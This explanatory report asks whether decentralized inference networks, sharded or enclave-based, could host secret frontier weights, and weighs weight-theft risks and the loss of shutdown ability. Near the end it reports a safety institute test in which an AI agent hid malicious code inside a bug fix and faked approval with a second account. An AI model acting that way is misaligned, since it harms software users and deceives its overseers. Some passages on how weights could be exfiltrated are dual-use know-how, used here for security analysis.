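# Whether decentralized inference networks could safely host proprietary frontier model weights

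## What decentralized inference networks are and which models they run

A decentralized inference network runs AI models on machines owned by many independent operators. ("Inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training one.) An operator can be a firm with racks of graphics processors or a person with a desktop computer that is idle most of the day. Each machine in the network is called a node. When a user sends a prompt, the network's software chooses one or more nodes to compute the answer, which the user receives much as they would from a company's own data center.

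These networks mostly run open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the files of their most capable models to themselves and sell or restrict access to the models. Such a model could join a decentralized network only if it could run on strangers' machines without leaving them with a copy. Whether that can work depends first on what a node has to hold to do its job.

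### Weights, tokens and copies

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A large language model has billions of them, while the software that runs it is short and fairly standard. To generate text, the software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (roughly four tokens for every three words). It looks up a row of numbers for each token in a table called the embedding, then sends these rows through dozens of layers in a fixed order. Each layer multiplies its input by its own weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The software uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again at the first layer. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through the whole model.

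Normally, a model's weights stay in readable form in the memory of whichever machine computes with them for as long as the model is in use. Encrypting the weights on disk or in transit does not protect them during that time. The exceptions require special hardware or special mathematics, and both have drawbacks.

Someone who steals a model's weights needs little else to abuse it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, lists only two further requirements. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, or the layout of its layers, which a thief may be able to work out from the weights. By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can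 retrain the model to drop its refusals.

A developer cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them. Whoever holds the copy can make more at almost no cost and run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't shut it off. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can change, a stolen model keeps working even after the company trains successors. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French firm Mistral in 2024.

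### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement, which Darkbloom uses, puts a whole model on every node. Eigen Labs' *Project Darkbloom* describes the network as a research initiative to run AI models on underused Macs. A request goes to a coordinator, a server in Google's cloud, which picks a suitable Mac, encrypts the request for that machine and forwards it. The Mac runs the model and returns the answer. To join, an operator picks models from a menu and the Darkbloom installer downloads them to the Mac, which needs enough memory to hold an entire model. A mid-2026 list in Darkbloom's *Decentralized Private AI Inference* gives 36 GB for a version of Google's Gemma with 26 billion parameters (another word for weights) and 256 GB for MiniMax M2.5 with 239 billion. There may be exceptions, since Darkbloom also mentions pairs of Macs that count as one provider.

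Every Darkbloom operator has complete models on their own machine. This would be the most exposed arrangement for a proprietary model, because one dishonest operator could leak the whole model. It also limits model size, since each model must fit on one operator's machine. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models, the most capable of their time, need terabytes of storage, several times what the largest model on that Darkbloom list required.

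Larger models need a second arrangement, pipeline sharding, in which the network splits the model into consecutive blocks of layers, called stages, and gives each stage to a different node. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced the system from which later ones descend. Its main test case was BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM fills 352 GB, so holding it would take 44 nodes with 8 GB of graphics memory each, or 22 if the weights were compressed to one byte per parameter.

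A Petals user runs a small client program, which looks for a chain of servers that together hold all the model's layers. The client uses its own copy of the embedding table to convert the prompt into rows of numbers, which it sends to the first server. That server runs its layers, and the resulting activations pass through the remaining servers in order. The client then computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one and repeats the process. Servers keep some results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the client keeps its past inputs so that another server can take over if one drops out.

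Two details of this design would be a problem if the model were secret. Petals users hold part of the weights themselves, because the client stores BLOOM's embedding table, which has 3.6 billion parameters. Servers also change which layers they hold. A new server takes over the blocks that are worst served, and all servers periodically check whether switching blocks would make the network faster. An operator who stayed long enough and saved every block could in principle collect a good part of the model alone. Borzunov and colleagues had no reason to prevent this, since BLOOM was free to download.

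More recent projects have kept the architecture and made it faster. Delphi Digital's (2026) survey of the field for crypto investors describes two of them, c0mpute and Parallax, which is from a company named Gradient Network. c0mpute's pseudonymous founder published a demonstration in which GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ran on seven graphics cards in six American states. It generated about 30 tokens per second, compared with about one for Petals. A second demonstration ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on three cards.

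In a sharded network, each operator holds only a fraction of the weights, which is usually why people hope such a network could host a secret model. But the fractions can be large. Splitting 744 billion parameters across seven cards puts an average of about 106 billion on each, and if seven different people owned the cards, they could reconstruct the whole model by pooling their files. The number of parties who can recover a secret this way is called the collusion threshold. Splitting the model among more operators would raise the threshold but slow inference, because each additional stage adds another trip across the internet for every token.

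Nodes in the third arrangement don't run a model. OpenGradient's *Inference Node* describes "LLM proxy nodes", which forward a user's prompt to OpenAI or Anthropic and return the answer with a cryptographic signature. The proxy software runs in an enclave, a part of a chip meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner, so that the operator cannot read the prompts. The weights stay in the laboratory's data center, and the laboratory can refuse a request or limit or close an account. Delphi Digital describes a related trade in which startups resell unused credit for Venice, a centralized AI service, and so decentralize only the selling and payment.

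So a network can truthfully offer Claude or GPT without hosting either. Listing a model whose weights are withheld is no evidence that anyone has solved the problem of keeping weights secret on strangers' machines. To judge that, one has to know which machines run the model.

OpenGradient also has local nodes, which run models on their operators' graphics processors. It lists Llama, Mistral and other open-source models for these nodes, along with custom ones. It describes support for private models as a future feature and says a user who wants to run one must set up a private node for it. Read literally, this means the model's owner supplies the machine, which keeps the weights off other operators' hardware.

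### What the model lists contain

Darkbloom's catalog changes as Macs join and leave, but OpenRouter's listing *Darkbloom* showed twelve models in late 2026. (OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many providers.) Eight are described as open or as having an open license: two Nemotron models from Nvidia, two Qwen models from Alibaba, Google's Gemma 4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a compressed 9-billion-parameter model from PrismML. The descriptions of the other four don't indicate whether the models are open or withheld: two older Qwen models, GLM 5.3 Flash from Z.ai, and a second PrismML model, a compressed version of an open-weight Qwen.

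The earlier Darkbloom list includes "Qwen3.5 27B Claude Opus 8-bit", which could be mistaken for Claude Opus, a model whose weights Anthropic has not released. The entry describes a 27-billion-parameter model that fits into 36 GB of memory. Names of this kind usually mean that someone has trained an open model further on text generated by the more famous model.

Other projects also build on open models. Umbra, a small network that also uses Macs, says in its *Threat model* that its providers host public models and that model weights "are not secret". According to Delphi Digital, Morpheus connects users to open-source models, and Dolphin grew out of a family of uncensored open models that its team had already published.

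Builders of these networks have a reason beyond convenience to use public weights. Delphi Digital regards decentralized inference chiefly as a hedge against censorship, by governments or by laboratories that withhold their models. Once weights are public and thousands of copies exist, no authority can take the model away, and a network of independent nodes keeps it available. Builders have so far designed for this permanence, whereas the developer of a withheld model wants to be able to take it away.

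A company could run a withheld model on such a network without telling anyone, and some may already have done so. Chutes, a platform on the Bittensor network, lets developers deploy packaged workloads on other people's graphics processors, and markets such as Akash and io.net rent out whole processors. But neither Darkbloom's lists nor OpenGradient's documentation names a withheld model that runs on an outside operator's machine.

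This leaves very little experience from which to judge whether the networks could keep proprietary weights safe. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it has no value. An operator who wants the weights of gpt-oss-20b can simply download them and has no need to extract them from a protected process. Even if no operator has stolen weights from these networks, there was nothing to steal, so their record is little evidence of how they would behave with a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

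### Secret weights, secret prompts and verified answers

Networks advertise security, often in strong terms. "Security" can refer to at least three different properties, and a network can have one without the others.

- Weight secrecy: the operator cannot obtain the model.
- Prompt secrecy: the operator cannot read what the user asks or what the model replies.
- Verified output: the user can check that the answer came from the promised model and not from a cheaper substitute.

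With open-weight models, only the second and third matter, and the networks sell both. Umbra, for example, lists the buyer's prompt, the output and a record of what ran as its protected data. Other advertising is vague and easy to misread. Darkbloom's *Cost-efficient private AI inference* claims that the operator cannot access prompts, responses or "model state", but does not explain whether model state means the weights or the temporary data for one user's conversation.

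Darkbloom claims less in its technical documentation than on its marketing page. It lists real obstacles to reading a program's memory, since the Mac refuses debuggers, blocks the usual ways of reading another program's memory and writes no memory dumps. But it also states that the process on the Mac handles the prompt in plain text, and that these measures reduce the risk without giving a cryptographic guarantee against the Mac's owner. The coordinator opens each request in memory to route and bill it, although the marketing page describes it as routing traffic it cannot read. Darkbloom makes no promise about weights in the documentation. An owner who got past the obstacles and could read the prompt in memory would presumably find the weights there too.

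Delphi Digital warns that splitting a model so that no node holds all of it does not guarantee users' privacy. Each node has to work on readable activations, and researchers have reconstructed prompts from activations with high accuracy. Sharding does give the weights some protection, though how much depends on who owns the other nodes.

Verifying a network's output can make it harder to keep the weights secret. Some networks settle disputes by having a third party repeat all or part of the computation and compare the results. That party needs the weights for the part it repeats, which is a serious problem if the model isn't open, because every independent checker becomes another holder of the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by letting a node prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the numbers inside. Delphi Digital estimates that they take roughly 10,000 times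 as much computation as the original task, or about 150 seconds per token for a Llama 3 model. Attestation, a signed statement from a chip about what code it is running, takes far less computation. Darkbloom uses it to check each Mac's software and settings before sending work. Attestation shows which program is running, but the weights stay secret only if the Mac's owner can't get around that program.

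### Safe against whom

Hosting a withheld model safely means that a given attacker does not obtain a usable copy of the weights. This definition excludes imitation through ordinary queries, in which someone collects many answers and trains a new model on them. RAND also counts that as a form of theft, but a customer can try it on any service that sells access, wherever the model runs.

The same RAND report provides the usual scale for classifying attackers, with five security levels defined by whom a system at each level could probably stop. The table lists only a few of the measures that RAND adds at each level.

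| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Sensitive data stay inside the organization; access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines for weights; software interfaces that resist copying; searches of the premises for hidden devices |
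| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; enclaves to protect weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

RAND drew up these levels with the help of about thirty experts and did not intend them as a formal standard. The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND made small corrections in June 2024 and has not replaced the levels since. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), presented as an extension of the older framework, defines a second set of levels for research know-how and renames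 the original ones WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level".

RAND wrote mainly for companies that guard their own premises, but in a decentralized network, the people who might steal the model own the premises. Three kinds of attacker account for most of what can go wrong.

A **curious operator** is one person with a single node, ordinary skills and no accomplices. Umbra's threat model describes such a provider, who owns the Mac, has full administrator rights and may be hostile. Of the attackers RAND considers, the operator most resembles an insider, and RAND's security levels include insiders only from SL3. But an employee at SL3 works in a guarded building that security staff search for hidden devices, while the operator can open the machine at home. Google faced a similar problem when it began shipping models in Chrome. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models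 in Chrome* calls hiding weights from users on their own devices "not feasible". That judgment concerns ordinary consumer machines and need not hold for special hardware, but it describes the problem a decentralized network starts with. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorized access to a model's weights to a few dozen people at most. Delphi Digital counted about 250 live nodes on Darkbloom at its peak, and each node's owner has physical access to whatever it stores.

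**A group of colluding operators** can pool what their nodes hold. In a sharded network, this gives them the full model once their nodes cover all the stages. In a whole-model network, collusion gains them nothing because each operator already has all the weights. One person can also do this alone in a permissionless network, where anyone can add a node without an identity check or approval, by registering many nodes under different names. Security researchers call these Sybil identities. RAND has no level for this attacker. The group may have no more money or skill than the amateurs of SL1, but it is dangerous because its members run the nodes that hold the weights.

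*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories, describes the strongest **state-backed thief** as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can do what the other two do and more. It can buy nodes, bribe or blackmail the people who run them, tamper with hardware before delivery and exploit flaws that nobody else has found.

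The defenses in that draft require almost the opposite of a decentralized network. Machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights sit in "weight enclaves", sealed-off sections of an isolated network (not the chip feature of the same name). Each enclave stays within a single building, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth keeps the weights from leaving even if the other defenses fail. A decentralized network would have to send the weights out to operators' machines before they could host the model. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that protection at SL5 requires secure sites and help from counterintelligence services, far beyond what private firms can provide.

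RAND concluded in 2024, though, that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the level of security needed against this last attacker, and the task force wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The draft is meant mainly for models that a laboratory uses internally to automate its own research. A model that the public can query over the internet already runs under looser conditions, so the security of a network that wants to host it should be compared with that of the data center where it runs today.

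## The case that open networks can host secret weights

Most decentralized networks run public weights, and their builders are content with that. A smaller number of people argue that an open network could run a model that none of its operators can copy. They want such a model for different reasons, and they disagree about who should control it once it is running.

### Paying the people who train a model

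Pluralis Research, a start-up founded by Alexander Long, makes the most developed argument that open networks can host secret weights. It wants independent contributors to train large models together on their own hardware and then run them for paying users.

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, begins with the cost of training. Writers of open-source software donate their time, but somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity needed to train a large model. He notes that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, far more than volunteers could supply. Grants can pay for smaller projects such as BLOOM, the model that Petals later served, which cost about €3 million in computing. But a grant pays for only one model and lets the funder steer the research. In Long's view, what people call open-source AI therefore depends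 on a few rich companies giving away an expensive product, and he expected them to stop as costs rose.

That prediction has held up only in part. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that Alibaba has released three closed models in a row, but that Moonshot's open Kimi K3 beat leading closed models on key benchmarks. Jake Brukhman, who wrote the article, founded CoinFund, a lead investor in Pluralis.

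If volunteers and grants can't pay for the largest models, contributors need some other return. Long rejects paying a fixed rate for each verified unit of computation because somebody would have to raise the money in advance, small cross-border payments would lose too much to fees, and contributors would have no reason to care whether the model was any good. He wants them to earn shares in the model instead. Users would pay to run it, and the revenue would go to those who trained it.

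A share in a model is worth something only if people have to pay to use the model, and nobody has to pay once the weights are public. Any contributor with a full copy could run it privately or undercut the others. A company avoids this by keeping the weights on its own servers, but strangers have no servers that they all trust. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, concludes that no participant or group of participants should be able to extract a usable model for less computing power than it would take to train one. Long calls such models "unmaterializable", meaning that the pieces exist on many machines but the whole never exists in one place.

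This shows why Pluralis needs secrecy but doesn't show that secrecy is possible. In 2024, Long treated whether it is possible as an open research problem. Pluralis has since proposed a method in which the network keeps altering the pieces, so that pieces saved at different times no longer fit together. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and restates the economic argument more precisely.

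They borrow the idea of excludability from economics, where it means the degree to which a seller can deny a product to people who don't pay. A cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, while the organizers of a fireworks display can't stop the neighbors from watching. To measure how excludable a model is, Long and colleagues define an excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = cost of obtaining an equivalent model ÷ cost of training the original

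Cost here means computing power, including what the attacker spends to take part in the network. Suppose the original model took $100 million of computing to train, and an attacker could collect every piece of it from an unprotected network for $100,000.

| What the attacker does | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the network's security and copies all the weights | Almost nothing | 0 |
| Rejoins an unprotected network until they have every piece | $100,000 | 0.001 |
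| Finds a shortcut that saves nine-tenths of the training | $10 million | 0.1 |
| Collects mismatched pieces and retrains them until they work together | $60 million | 0.6 |
| Trains a new model from published code and data | $100 million | 1 |

0.6 is the lowest ratio that Long and colleagues found when they retrained mismatched pieces of a small model. They think anything above 0.1 is very likely out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions. In this example, 0.1 means $10 million, which would stop a curious operator but not a large competitor or a state-backed thief with a budget of up to $1 billion. The ratio is the share of the original training cost that a thief must still pay, so whether the thief can afford it depends on the model. If the model cost $1 million to train, a thief facing a ratio of 0.6 would pay only $600,000.

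The definition also assumes the best possible attack. A laboratory test can therefore only put an upper bound on the ratio, since somebody may later find a cheaper attack. The word "equivalent" allows some tolerance in performance, so a thief who would settle for a somewhat worse model may spend less than the ratio suggests.

The ratio is also harder to apply to a model like Claude or GPT. Pluralis assumes that the code and training data can be public, in which case anyone with enough money could train the model from scratch. Developers who withhold a model's weights usually keep its code and data secret too. A rival with plenty of computing power might gain more from stolen pieces than the ratio implies, because the pieces contain the results of methods and data that the rival can't buy.

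### Trusting the chip instead of the operator

Manifold Labs, which runs a computing marketplace called Targon, doesn't need to split the model. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Intel, argues that a few large cloud providers set the prices and security arrangements for cloud computing, while independent owners have idle hardware. The paper adds that "decentralization does not eliminate the trust problem: it redistributes it." Customers with valuable models would like cheaper machines but have no reason to trust the people who own them.

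Manifold relies on enclaves, which in recent Intel and Nvidia chips can cover an entire virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) and the graphics processors attached to it. Manifold sends the operator an encrypted virtual machine, which receives its disk key only after attestation shows that it is running the expected software on genuine hardware. On this argument, the operator does not need to be honest. Manifold lets operators stay "anonymous and unverified", and its chief executive, Robert Myers, says the aim is to enforce trust through the network's own rules rather than operators' reputations.

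Manifold promises the protection that the owner of a withheld model would need. Patidar and colleagues include model weights in what an operator must not be able to read, which goes further than the promises in Darkbloom's technical documentation. They also assume a powerful attacker who physically possesses the machine, controls its operating system and may be working with other operators.

But they then assume that this attacker can't break the chip's cryptography, forge its signatures or get the keys held by the hardware authorities, and that Intel's and Nvidia's isolation works as designed. If so, the operator can't read the weights, more or less by definition. The disagreement is over whether these assumptions still hold when the attacker owns the chip and has unlimited time alone with it.

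Customers also have to trust someone other than the operator. Patidar and colleagues list Intel and Nvidia as trusted, and operators, the network connection and the validators (participants who check the nodes) as untrusted. Manifold appears on neither list, although its software builds every virtual machine and its key service controls which ones are unlocked. A laboratory might accept this, since it presumably trusts its chip suppliers and cloud companies already, but it would still have to trust a different set of companies.

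### Secrecy with a proof

Secret sharing can offer a mathematical proof that certain people learn nothing, which neither Pluralis nor Manifold can. Suppose an owner wants three parties to hold the number 42 without any of them knowing it. The arithmetic uses only the numbers from 0 to 99 and starts again from 0 after 99. The owner picks two shares at random, say 17 and 88, and chooses the third so that all three add up to 42. The third share here is 37, because 17 + 88 + 37 = 142, which counts as 42. Someone who has two of the shares still knows nothing about the number, however much computing power they have, because each possible third share would give a different answer and all are equally likely.

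An owner could share every weight in a model this way. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, and they can multiply them by exchanging messages that also look random. Since a language model consists largely of additions and multiplications, a group of operators could in principle run one without any of them being able to read its weights. They would need no special chip, and they wouldn't depend on a way of disguising the weights that somebody might one day undo. But the proof in this example holds only as long as the three parties don't pool their shares, and many methods for computing on shares also require the parties to follow the instructions.

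Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has applied this line of thought to open networks. According to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Buterin on the Challenges Between Crypto and AI, Warns ‘Tread Carefully’*, his 2024 essay "The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications" cites the arrival of "much more powerful" cryptography, including secure multi-party computation, as a reason to expect useful applications of AI on blockchains. The most ambitious is a single decentralized AI that other applications could rely on. He thinks this has promise, including for AI safety, but is the hardest of his four categories of application to get right, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*.

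Buterin also gives a reason to hide such a model. Ben's Bites' *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications by Vitalik* summarizes his point that openness is the only way to make something truly secure in cryptography, but makes an AI model much more vulnerable. An attacker who has the weights can search them for inputs that make the model fail. An AI that many applications depend on is therefore safer with secret weights, but if nobody is to own it, no single party can be allowed to hold the secret. Buterin is describing a shared public tool rather than a product that a company rents out, but both would need a model that hosts can run without being able to read its weights.

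The main weakness of cryptographic methods is the amount of computation they require. An abstract that Schneier quotes in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* says cryptographers have made significant advances in scaling these methods, but that the methods still limit the size and complexity of what people can compute. Pluralis has strong reason to want a proof of secrecy, but Long and colleagues dismiss cryptographic methods as too computationally demanding at scale.

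### Keeping capable models out of a few hands

Many supporters of decentralized AI care more about the concentration of power than about paying contributors or renting out idle machines. Konwinski (2026) observes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and that universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research. He thinks a few organizations' incentives are pushing the field toward concentration without anyone having planned it.

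Others worry about losing access. Yang (2026) warns founders in *95% of Companies Get Zero Return on AI Investment* that features built on a closed model "can be turned off with a policy change", and points to Gradient, the company behind Parallax, as an alternative. Fair Observer extends the argument to governments: "A data center can be outspent, sanctioned, or seized." A network spread over millions of machines has no single building for police to enter or a sanctions office to name.

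But a fear of concentrated power isn't by itself a reason to host secret weights. Konwinski argues from open science, in which researchers publish their results. Open weights also already protect people against being cut off. Hosting secret weights matters only if the best models are closed and the open ones aren't good enough.

The Decentralization Research Center doubts that people need the best models for this purpose. Its October 2026 report, *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, draws on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. It finds that frontier-scale training and chip manufacturing remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and do not depend on matching the frontier. If so, the Center has little reason to want Claude or GPT on a decentralized network, since it can pursue its aims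 with weaker models that anyone may copy.

Buterin himself has doubts. In the opening lines of *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, as reproduced by Crypto Craft, he gives the idea that decentralized cryptocurrency could balance out centralized AI as an example of a connection that is easy to draw "at a superficial vibe level". The uses he considers most promising are more modest, with AIs taking part in markets and other systems that work much as before. ForkLog reports that when he returned to the subject in February 2026, he stressed human freedom and security, and said he still worried that people think about AI and Ethereum from completely separate philosophical positions.

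### Who may switch the model off

Pluralis wants to charge for access, but the political argument is for access that nobody can take away. Long tries to combine the two. He says that models should be "a fundamental public good with guaranteed access", but in the network he describes, nobody can run the model without a credential. Contributors earn credentials by training the model and can sell them. Each credential works once and then goes back to a contributor, who can sell it again.

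A network that refuses people who don't pay can't guarantee access for everyone. It could still guarantee that no company or official can turn away a customer who has the money. That would address Yang's complaint about policy changes, but not his complaint about prices.

Besides payment, the developer of a withheld model wants the power to refuse dangerous customers, stop misuse and retire old versions. Manifold's design could preserve these powers, because a virtual machine can't unlock its disk until the key service approves it. Whoever controls that service, or a government that gives them orders, could withdraw the model just as easily even if hundreds of strangers owned the hardware.

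A network like Pluralis comes closer to satisfying the political argument. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, and that people could use such a network to offer harmful services "without fear of takedown". They suggest that a diverse group of participants should monitor the model together and enforce rules on its use. This arrangement suits a model that its contributors trained and own jointly. A laboratory that put its own model there might be safe from theft, but the other participants, not the laboratory, would decide whether to shut the model down.

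With secret sharing, the owner chooses how many operators it takes to recover the weights, and a higher number makes theft harder but lets fewer operators stop the model. Suppose five operators hold shares and any three can recover the weights. Two operators who collude learn nothing, but three who refuse to take part leave too few to run the model. If recovery takes all five, theft requires all five to collude, but any one of them can shut the model down.

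Even a network that nobody controls can lose a model. A model that never exists in one place survives only while somebody keeps running every stage, whereas an open-weight model survives as long as one full copy does. Long and colleagues keep several copies of each stage in case operators leave, although every extra copy gives an attacker another chance to obtain that stage. Operators run the stages for pay, so they might leave if customers moved to a better model, and the old one could then disappear without anyone deciding to shut it down.

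## The cases that they cannot, should not or need not

People who want secret weights on open networks disagree about who should control the model, and their critics object for different reasons. Some doubt that a network of strangers could keep the weights secret. Others worry that it could, because nobody might then be able to stop a dangerous model. Many people who build these networks see no need for secret weights. These objections often appear together, but they rest on separate evidence.

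### They cannot: every operator is another way in

A laboratory protects its weights largely by limiting how many people and machines can reach them, but a permissionless network grows by adding people and machines. Google's Chromium project came close to making this argument when it said that hiding weights from users on their own devices was infeasible. Much of the reasoning behind the argument comes from Anthropic, but its rules cover its own systems and suppliers, so applying them to a stranger's machine requires some inference.

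Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's review of the company's report. One reason is that Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Another is that it is closing the easier ways to misuse or imitate its models, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Hundreds of anonymous providers should be a much larger concern than a few professional ones.

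Suppose each operator with a full copy of a model has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five operators and about 92% with 250. Anthropic makes the general point in its safety roadmap, describing security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link".

The calculation assumes that one dishonest operator is enough to steal the model, but secret sharing removes that assumption. If five operators hold shares and a thief needs all five, the same 1% risk per operator gives a one in ten billion chance of theft, provided the five act independently. Adding operators can then make theft harder. The objection is therefore very strong against a network that puts the whole model on every machine, as Darkbloom does. If a network divides the secret, a critic also has to show that somebody can undo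 the division or that the operators aren't independent.

Anthropic's current controls give an idea of what a network would have to replace. ai.rud.is lists ten from the August report, and Anthropic added the physical security of data centers to its roadmap in October 2026. The table groups them by purpose, and its last column is an inference about a machine with an unidentified owner.

| Anthropic's control | Purpose | On an anonymous operator's machine |
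|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Slow the copying of large files | No: the operator can copy readable weights to a drive in the same room |
| Two-party approval for access to weights | Stop one employee from acting alone | Only when the network releases the key; after that the operator is alone with the machine |
| List of approved programs | Block unknown software | Inside an enclave, if the enclave works as designed |
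| Hardware security keys, device authorization, hourly re-authentication | Check who is logging in | Yes, but a dishonest owner can pass these checks too |
| Limits on where weights are stored and where privileged commands come from | Keep weights and administrators in known places | No, if anyone can join from anywhere |
| Network segmentation | Keep an intruder from moving between systems | Only in part: the operator controls the local network |
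| Central monitoring | Detect unusual activity | Only what the software can report, not what the owner does to the hardware |
| Physical security | Keep intruders away from the machines | No: the possible intruder owns the machine |

Bandwidth limits work because text is tiny compared with weights. A data center that let only 10 megabits per second leave could still send a great many answers, but a thief would need more than nine days to copy one terabyte. Pipeline sharding makes such a limit less useful even before anyone tampers with a machine, because nodes send activations instead of text. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the small models that Long and colleagues tested, the activations for one token are 2,048 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 4 kilobytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the token's text.

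Most of what the anonymous machine could offer in place of these controls depends on an enclave. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how a developer could use enclaves to run a model at a cloud provider, or even on a customer's premises, without sharing the weights with the host. But the host has to guarantee that the chip's signing key hasn't leaked and that the hardware correctly measures the code it runs. The host can also promise to keep its staff away from the controls that copy or reconfigure machines. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro system to shut out its own operators, put that guarantee in its terms of service and had a third party check it. An anonymous operator could make the same promise, but a developer would have nobody to sue if the operator broke it.

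Such guarantees matter more as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft once a model can help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model can replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, or can automate AI research. Anthropic presents these as goals for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone.

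Some of the laboratories' own systems do not meet their current security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI now requires its strictest safeguards for work with Astra, and it kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to environments that met the new requirements. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon.

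Still, a network doesn't have to be perfect to match current practice. Anthropic designed its current protections, known as ASL-3, to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that exploit new chains of software flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. When it took insiders out of scope in 2025, it reasoned partly that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. That reasoning doesn't apply to a permissionless network, where Anthropic would not choose the people with physical access or know how many there were. A corporate spy, whom ASL-3 is meant to stop, could sign up as an operator.

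### They should not: nobody could stop the model

If someone solved the secrecy problem, the network might protect a dangerous model from everyone, including people with good reason to examine it or turn it off. Long and colleagues accept in their broader-impact statement that their models "prevent the ability to inspect or disable model weights", which rules out safety evaluations and content moderation.

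The method keeps changing the activations that nodes pass on, in one setup every 30 seconds. A researcher who trained a tool to find signs of deception in those activations would presumably have to start again after each change. An open-weight model is easier to study because anyone can download it, although nobody can recall it either. The network would have one safety advantage over open weights, because users without the weights couldn't retrain the model to drop its refusals.

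But a model's refusals are only part of what makes it safe to sell. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 comes with more classifiers, separate programs that screen traffic and block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Whoever runs the software around the model can therefore decide which of the two a customer gets.

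The UK AI Security Institute has tested what such models do without the usual safeguards. In July 2026 it ran one challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project by hiding it inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to fake approval of the change.

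These were tests, and the institute could end them. Anthropic could also cut off access in April 2026, after learning that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several of its models, including Mythos Preview. It contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Central control had not prevented the intrusion, and Anthropic learned of it only from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also took almost a year to notice that it had switched off its biological-weapons classifiers for the vendors who supply it with human feedback. A company that can cut off access may still be slow to do so, but even a prompt warning would be of little help on a network where no one has that ability.

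Detecting misuse may also require records that a decentralized network wouldn't keep. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because a hacking campaign can consist of many requests that look harmless one at a time. It says it caught several attacks only by examining requests together. A network that hides every prompt from its operators and keeps no central record would protect honest users' privacy, but it couldn't find attackers this way.

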